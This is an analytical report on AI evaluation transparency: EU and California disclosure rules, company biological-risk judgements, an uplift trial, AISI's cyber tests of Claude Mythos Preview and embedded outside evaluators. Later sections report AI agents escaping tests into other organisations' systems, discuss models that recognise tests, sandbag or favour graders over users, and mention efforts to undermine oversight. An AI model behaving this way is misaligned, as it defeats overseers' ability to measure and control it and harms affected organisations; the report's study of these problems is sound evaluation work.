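### What the law makes public

Governments have begun to require information that companies won't volunteer. According to the European Commission, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, adopt a copyright policy, and give officials technical documentation on request. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test their models and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. In California, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers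 with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law or code | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content; a list of models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, including training compute; reports of serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | The full frameworks and model reports |
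| California's SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks; a transparency report on each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents; large developers' summaries of risk from internal use of their models |

The AI Act therefore gives European officials a right to the figure that Epoch AI has to estimate, but when that right applies depends on a model's release date. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4.5 several months before the cutoff and GPT-5 five days after it. The Commission can already ask for GPT-5's compute, but OpenAI has until August 2027 to prepare the documents for GPT-4.5, the model that experts want to compare with GPT-5.

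The public gets much less information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets only "a common minimal baseline" for what developers publish about their training data. A newspaper can learn from a summary of sources that a company probably used the newspaper's website, but the summary is too coarse to show whether the training data contained a particular benchmark's questions. SB 53 covers developers based on how much compute they use, but it doesn't require them to publish the amount. It also lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they describe and justify the omissions.

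### The Commission's first requests

The Commission's AI Office has received information from developers and discussed compliance with them since August 2025, according to the European Commission, but it could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the more plausible date for them, 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

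The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. One set asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other asked about copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or joined the earlier informal talks. More than a year after the duty took effect, many developers had apparently not met even the minimum requirements.

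The Commission at first kept the recipients' names confidential. In October, its digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). By then attention had moved to the incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

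She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A company can't hand over information it doesn't have, even under a binding request, though the request may prompt it to search its records and find out.

The rules also leave a gap for unreleased models. The Commission doesn't apply them while a company is testing a model, an official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, unless the model escapes from the test and affects the European market. Some legal experts think the Act doesn't cover models in testing at all. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as late as January. Those proceedings could lead to a court ruling on whether the Act covers models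 in testing. Until then, the Commission can't count on seeing the most capable systems before they are released.

### Can an international panel see any of it?

The AI Office can't freely pass confidential information to Bengio's writers or the UN Panel. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the law, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may share such information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, but this exception doesn't cover a panel of scientists. California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports the state receives, although officials may share them with other parts of government.

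The EU has its own scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Bengio is a member, according to Punto Informatico. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), who was an informal reviewer of the 2026 Report. Both men could therefore see a developer's confidential figures through the panel and be unable to use them in their work on the Report. Bengio might even have to approve a sentence calling a quantity uncertain after he had read the exact number.

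The law still allows developers to consent to disclosure or publish the information themselves, and officials to release findings that don't reveal any company's secrets. From 2027, California must publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives, which would give a panel its first official figures on how often such incidents happen. European drug regulators have set a precedent for going further by giving outside researchers access to companies' trial data.

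The AI Office could publish how many models fall into each tenfold range of training compute, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. This would reveal little about any company's methods, and Epoch AI could use it to check whether its estimates are too high or too low overall. Similar counts for contamination would be harder to produce, because developers would first have to look for overlap between their training data and the test questions.

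## Biological weapons risk: company findings that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from chips and electricity, but they have much less evidence for checking a developer's judgement that its model might help someone make a biological weapon. The 2026 Report relies on such judgements. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Every source they cite for this in their section on biological risks has the asterisk that marks company evidence.

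The examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The cases of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent show how much of the evidence a government can see.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. They include programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological information. The relevant threshold is a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

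According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 required the new protections. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for them.

One of those tests was a small uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The groups had 8 to 10 members, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute lists no such trial for the six other companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

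Anthropic also had specialists red-team Opus 4 by trying to get dangerous help from it. They reported "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, according to the company's system card, as quoted by The Stack. But the model also made "critical errors" that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic does not describe the threats it considered most important, because it fears that details could encourage misuse. It also removed passages from its account of the safeguards. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the internal version has more information that could help attackers, but also more proprietary information and unfinished analysis. Only the first is a security reason, and readers can't tell how much of the missing text it accounts for.

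### What OpenAI published

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, can search the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI has no "definitive evidence" that the model can do this and calls the decision precautionary. Earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI thought several small improvements could together carry a model across it.

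The published scores are mixed:

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models | All the models beat the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | All the models scored below the median expert's 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
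| Ten questions that require searching the scientific literature | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |

The last result comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. It probably exaggerates the improvement, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent also apparently changed during the testing and began to give quick answers with little research, so its scores on two other sets of questions fell below o3's. An outside tester who reaches a model through the developer's own service can't prevent such changes.

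OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought the model would particularly help people who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. This is weaker evidence about novices, the group in OpenAI's definition, than about graduate students.

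OpenAI did not publish the model's answers or some of the question sets. It also doesn't say what score on any of these tests would count as meaningful help, so readers can't tell how far the model was from the threshold.

### How far security justifies the gaps

The hardest questions and a model's best answers could help someone build a weapon, so companies have good reason to withhold them. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers who run or publish studies of weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Some of the relevant data, particularly on governments' use of AI, is classified.

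Security doesn't justify every omission, however. A company wouldn't reveal how to build a weapon by publishing the number of people in a trial, the size of the difference between groups or the score that would have changed its decision.

Critics have found similar problems with the companies' claims about their protections. *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post on the system card, says OpenAI's standard for "High" security is so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Another post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, notes that Anthropic "ruled out" needing the next level of protection, ASL-4, without having publicly defined that level. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that in 2024 the company had changed how its levels worked. Still, "ruled out" is a much stronger claim than "could not rule out", and readers had no published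 standard to check it against.

### What "could not rule out" means

Tests can show that a model gives meaningful help with biological weapons, show that it doesn't, or leave the question open. Anthropic says its policy requires stronger protections unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The company therefore adds safeguards both when it finds danger and when it can't rule it out. An outsider who knows only that a model has the safeguards can't tell which was the reason.

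A company can reasonably add safeguards even if it thinks the danger is unlikely. Let p be the probability of a disaster that the safeguards would prevent, L the damage it would do and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the damage would be 1,000 times the burden of the safeguards, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to justify them. Safeguards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate users, so the decision to use them shows that the company took the possibility seriously, but not that it thought the model was probably dangerous.

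A company with imprecise tests can rule out less risk than one with good tests, even if their models are identical. The number of models with extra safeguards could therefore rise because the tests have become so easy that they no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones.

The 2026 Report's account, in which inconclusive tests led to safeguards, is a little too simple for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had partly decided on them in advance. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and to start improving them early.

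Much of what governments would like to know about these models was unknown even to the developers. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating the model and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. If Anthropic had published everything, outsiders could have judged the quality of its tests but might still not have learned whether the model gave novices significant help.

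### How the 2026 Report and the press worded it

Bengio and colleagues generally distinguish precautions from findings. They write of a "possibility" that developers could not exclude, and in a box on the companies' decisions they quote OpenAI's statement about the lack of definitive evidence. They are less careful in the executive summary, where they write only that the models might "assist novices" and leave out "meaningfully". That word made the finding important, since even an encyclopaedia can assist a novice to some degree.

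They make a stronger claim about uplift trials, writing that in a "real-world uplift study", AI without safeguards provided "substantial assistance" compared with the internet alone. Their source is Anthropic's trial, in which people wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The trial fits their definition of an uplift study, but many readers will take "real-world" to mean laboratory work. They also criticise earlier trials for small samples without mentioning that this one had only 8 to 10 people per group, though they do add that larger studies are needed.

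News coverage of the companies' announcements varied more. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's classification meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence for that conclusion. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* called the product "a high bio-risk tool". Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), was also too strong, although the article's first sentence said "might raise".

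Other outlets kept the distinction. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explained that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold. *Risky Business*, from the biosecurity organisation NTI, attributed the judgement to OpenAI and described it as precautionary. OpenAI's wording may have contributed to the confusion, because "High capability" sounds like a test result. OpenAI used the same label and almost the same explanation for GPT-5 three weeks later.

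### A public trial with 153 novices

Bengio and colleagues mention a larger uplift study, funded by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) appears to report this trial. It came out on 18 February, 15 days after the 2026 Report.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the process of producing a virus. The staff who assessed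 their work did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the result is very weak evidence that either group was better.

The AI group did better on some other measures. 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

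Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

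### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds with the words "significantly" and "meaningfully". If a doubling of the success rate counts as meaningful, the trial's interval includes both meaningful help and no help at all. The trial does not contradict the companies, because it did not rule out meaningful help. It also does not show that the models had crossed the threshold, because it did not rule out small effects.

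The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an increase. A standard calculation shows they would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

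Hong and colleagues also tested a different task from Anthropic's. Their participants worked in an equipped laboratory with the materials on hand, while Anthropic's had to plan how to acquire a weapon. Both results could be right if AI helps a lot with planning but only a little with laboratory work.

An average over 77 students may also be a poor guide to how much a model would help the people governments worry about. OpenAI's experts thought the real threat was a persistent, resourceful novice, who might get much more out of a model than a student working four hours a day for pay. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

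The trial is still the best public evidence on this question, because it makes very large average effects unlikely and shows that good scores on biology questions don't translate directly into laboratory success. But it wasn't entirely independent of the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum was represented on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design.

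### What companies said in 2026

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's evidence, reports that by September 2026 the company already treated several of its best models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic was also assessing its best models against a newer threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use such a weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not do this.

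Anthropic is again taking a precaution when it "treats" a model as able to help. This does not mean the company has answered the question it left open about Opus 4 in 2025.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's reporting on risk has also put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the company's overall assessment, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic says that the model gives "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, and that this judgement is uncertain. Journalists are less likely to misread "limited" than "could not rule out", but outsiders can't easily test either claim.

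Anthropic often describes a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes from tests in biology and other areas that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its risk summary that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons save work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model can carry over to the others. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) condenses its assessments into a short summary for each model. These summaries are convenient for officials but do not replace the underlying results.

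Assessors also have to say which version of a model they mean. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional protections in biology, so most customers may not be able to use all of the model's capabilities in that field.

### What outsiders have checked

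Some outsiders have tested models directly, as SecureBio did with ChatGPT agent. The contents page of Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists biological red-teaming with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But developers generally publish such results in their own documents, and readers can't tell what else the testers found.

Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of biological or chemical risk for Mythos 5.1, although it gave third parties an early version to study other dangers. The *Review* agrees with the company's conclusion about CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model may have had far fewer resources than the human participants, which could have made it look weaker than it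 was. Because the reviewers had only public evidence, they could judge whether the conclusion followed from what Anthropic published, but not whether Anthropic had left out something important.

They recommend a better arrangement, in which an outside assessor sees the non-public data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion without the hazardous details. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports this way. An international panel could cite such a conclusion as independent evidence even if its own members had never seen the data.

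### Whether a panel should report these judgements

An assessment that left out everything outsiders can't check would give governments a misleading picture, because few outside the companies can test the models without their safeguards. If Bengio and colleagues had omitted the 2025 decisions, a minister might have concluded that nobody had found a reason for concern. The decisions themselves are also public, since each company announced what it had done and why.

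The argument for leaving company findings out of an international assessment is that inclusion would give them unwarranted authority. People tend to drop a claim's qualifications when they repeat it, as Fortune did within a day of OpenAI's announcement. Companies may also benefit from warning that a model is dangerously capable, because the warning advertises the model's capability. Agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they consult some of the same specialists and exchange views through the Frontier Model Forum.

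On balance, panels should report these judgements, but as decisions by named companies rather than as evidence that AI helps novices. To make misquotation difficult, they could say in one sentence, for example, that Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it had not determined whether the model crossed the company's threshold, and that outsiders had not seen all the evidence.

Panels should also name the major developers that have published no comparable judgement. Otherwise, companies that test for biological risk and report their doubts will look more dangerous than companies that never test.

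## Claude Mythos Preview: assessing a model that few outsiders could test

Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4 while withholding part of the evidence about it, but with Claude Mythos Preview it restricted access to the model as well. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output. Anyone assessing the model therefore depended on Anthropic, the organisations it chose as users and the few outside testers it gave access to.

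### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. A university group that only wanted to check Anthropic's claims had no obvious way to qualify for access.

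Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check part of this claim without using the model, because any competent programmer can study a repaired flaw and judge how serious it was. Anthropic described three examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and reported that the software's maintainers had fixed all three.

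The total number of flaws is harder to check because Anthropic would not describe those that nobody had fixed yet. For many of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code doesn't reveal the text, but it would change if anyone altered a word. When Anthropic releases the document, readers can use the hash to confirm that it existed in April, but not to learn how many false alarms the model raised.

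Other claims rested on Anthropic's word. It said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on several programming tests and had found nearly all the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic referred readers to its own system card for more on the model's capabilities and safety.

### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access and used its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025.

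AISI also had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Much of that lead came from the three complete runs. The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. On most attempts, then, Mythos Preview got only a little further than Opus 4.6 did on average, although leaving out any model's best runs lowers its average.

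A newer version did better in May, finishing the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI report quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, luck would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because one genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the test conditions.

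AISI's April tests favoured the attacker. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. The simulations had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. An international panel could use that wording almost unchanged.

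AISI's comparisons are most reliable between models from the past year or so. It has made its tests harder over the years, and it let recent models use up to 100 million tokens on the 32-step attack but stopped some older ones at 10 million. *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, is therefore only partly right that AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems like for like because it had run the same tests since 2023.

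The press simplified the May result. The Decoder's headline, "New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations", is accurate, but there were only two simulations, and the model failed seven of its ten attempts at the second.

### What reached the panels

The 2026 Report could not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced four months after the evidence cut-off. The cut-off also left the report with an old estimate of how fast AI's cyber capabilities were growing. In November 2025, according to The Decoder, AISI thought they were doubling every eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. It isn't yet clear whether they began a new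 trend or were a single jump.

The UN Panel's July 2026 report covered Mythos but relied heavily on Anthropic's account. AISI's April results would have been a better starting point, because AISI has no model to sell and stated the weaknesses of its own tests.

Independent academics couldn't repeat AISI's tests, mainly because they lacked Anthropic's permission to use the model. Once participants' free credits ran out, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, and ten attempts would cost at most $125,000. A university could afford that, even if it could never afford to train a frontier model.

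On 6 October Anthropic widened access by expanding a programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. But a test of Mythos 5.1 would not repeat the tests of April or May, which used two different versions under the name "Mythos Preview". A panel that cites "Mythos Preview" should say which version it means.

### What testers may see and publish

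Developers decide who gets access to a model before deployment, and a contract usually sets the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Testers receive early versions of a model and selected results from OpenAI's own evaluations. If a test requires it, they may also get a version with fewer safeguards, or access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI offers to pay every tester, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

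OpenAI has much more control over what testers publish. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it checks texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt from the agreements makes everything an unreleased model produces confidential, along with anything the tester learns by using it. Another also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester might need permission even to explain the restrictions.

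In one of the excerpts, researchers may freely publish results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Such permission never applies to a model that a company doesn't release to the public, so outsiders can say least about the models that are hardest for them to test. The same contract lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but an annual assessment will have had two more editions by then.

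A right of approval can matter even if the company never uses it, as with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI doesn't say whether Anthropic read the text before publication. A sentence on this would have helped anyone who wanted to cite the results.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The report states near the start that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but they know that METR has risked its reputation by saying so.

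### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and do no other significant business with the company.

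Anthropic has carried out much of its pledge with one evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto what the evaluators publish. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

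Other evaluators have weaker terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, the kind of tie the open letter's signatories wanted to exclude.

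OpenAI's programme is narrower so far. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Developer's control over publication |
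|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts for pre-deployment tests (2025) | Early versions of a model; sometimes its reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards | Written approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Redaction of confidential information |
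| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes this as less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the point comes from OpenAI's own footnote. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) likens to contract work.

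Critics also object that assessors have limited access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to speak to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. But at the end of November, OpenAI had not given outsiders what Altman promised in September, and Transluce was not due to start until early December.

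Even the restricted arrangements could help panels distinguish withheld information from unknown information. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. An assessor who reads that OpenAI declined a request knows that disclosure by OpenAI, as well as further experiments, could fill the gap.

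However, panels shouldn't expect many new figures. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information, including on compute and training, is commercially sensitive, and that its evaluators will therefore share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The reports may also arrive late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for an exploitable security flaw, but the delay can make a finding miss an assessment's cut-off.

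### Models that recognise tests

An evaluator with full access can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would break a rule in a share q of real situations, but recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show a rate of:

observed rate = (1 − r) × q

Suppose a model breaks a rule 5% of the time in real use, but recognises 80% of tests and follows the rule in those. The tester would then see the rule broken in only 1% of tests. The tester can't work back to the true rate without knowing what share of tests the model recognises, and the developer may not know that either.

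Mythos Preview's successes in AISI's tests are good evidence of ability even if the model knew it was in a simulation, because it couldn't have completed a 32-step attack by pretending. Its failures are weaker evidence of inability, because a model can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. We also learn little from the tests about whether the model would attack a network without instructions, because AISI instructed it to attack. A model might even attack a simulation more readily than a real company because it knows that nobody will be hurt.

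Access to a model's chain of thought helps because the model sometimes writes there that it suspects a test. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had let several organisations read this reasoning to spot sandbagging. But the method fails if the model doesn't write its suspicions down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. That work also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. Apollo will now examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine oversight.

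Embedded evaluators can also observe how models behave in a company's daily work, where there may be no test for the models to detect. Apollo plans to do this at OpenAI, but the amount of material makes it difficult. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people. More access might have left them with even more unread records.

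### Can a government institute replace open replication?

In most sciences, a surprising result becomes credible when rival laboratories reproduce it. For Mythos Preview, governments instead had an evaluation by AISI, which designed its own tests, applied them to models from competing companies and published a result that was less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement. Open replication would have been unsafe, because giving a model with these abilities to every interested laboratory would have defeated the purpose of restricting it. METR's separate estimate of a time horizon of at least 16 hours also supports the view that the model was a large advance.

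The weakness of AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is that it depended on Anthropic's permission. A company that expects a bad result can offer less testing time, an older version of the model or no access. Panels then see tests mainly of models whose developers cooperate. System cards have the same selection problem, but here it arises earlier, when developers decide what outsiders can test. AISI is also a single team. If its simulated network happened to suit one company's models, AISI probably would not notice, though a second laboratory with a different simulation might.

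Bengio's team has another reason to be careful, because AISI houses the secretariat of its report. If the next edition relies on AISI's results for its main cyber findings, critics could fairly say that one part of the institute is endorsing another. The results may still be the best available, but the team would need to disclose the connection next to the findings.

A government institute can replace open replication when the claim is limited to a named version of a model having done a stated task under stated conditions. It is a poor replacement when the claim is that a model is safe or can't do something. Such a claim needs many teams trying different approaches, because one team's failure may only show that it didn't try the right thing. As an example of what another team can add, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems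 and found several new vulnerabilities.

Developers could allow some of the missing replication without releasing a restricted model. Two or three university groups could test it at AISI, under the same security rules, with simulations they had built themselves. Ten long attempts would cost each group at most about $125,000 at Anthropic's prices. Anthropic has already committed up to $100 million in free use to the organisations in Project Glasswing.

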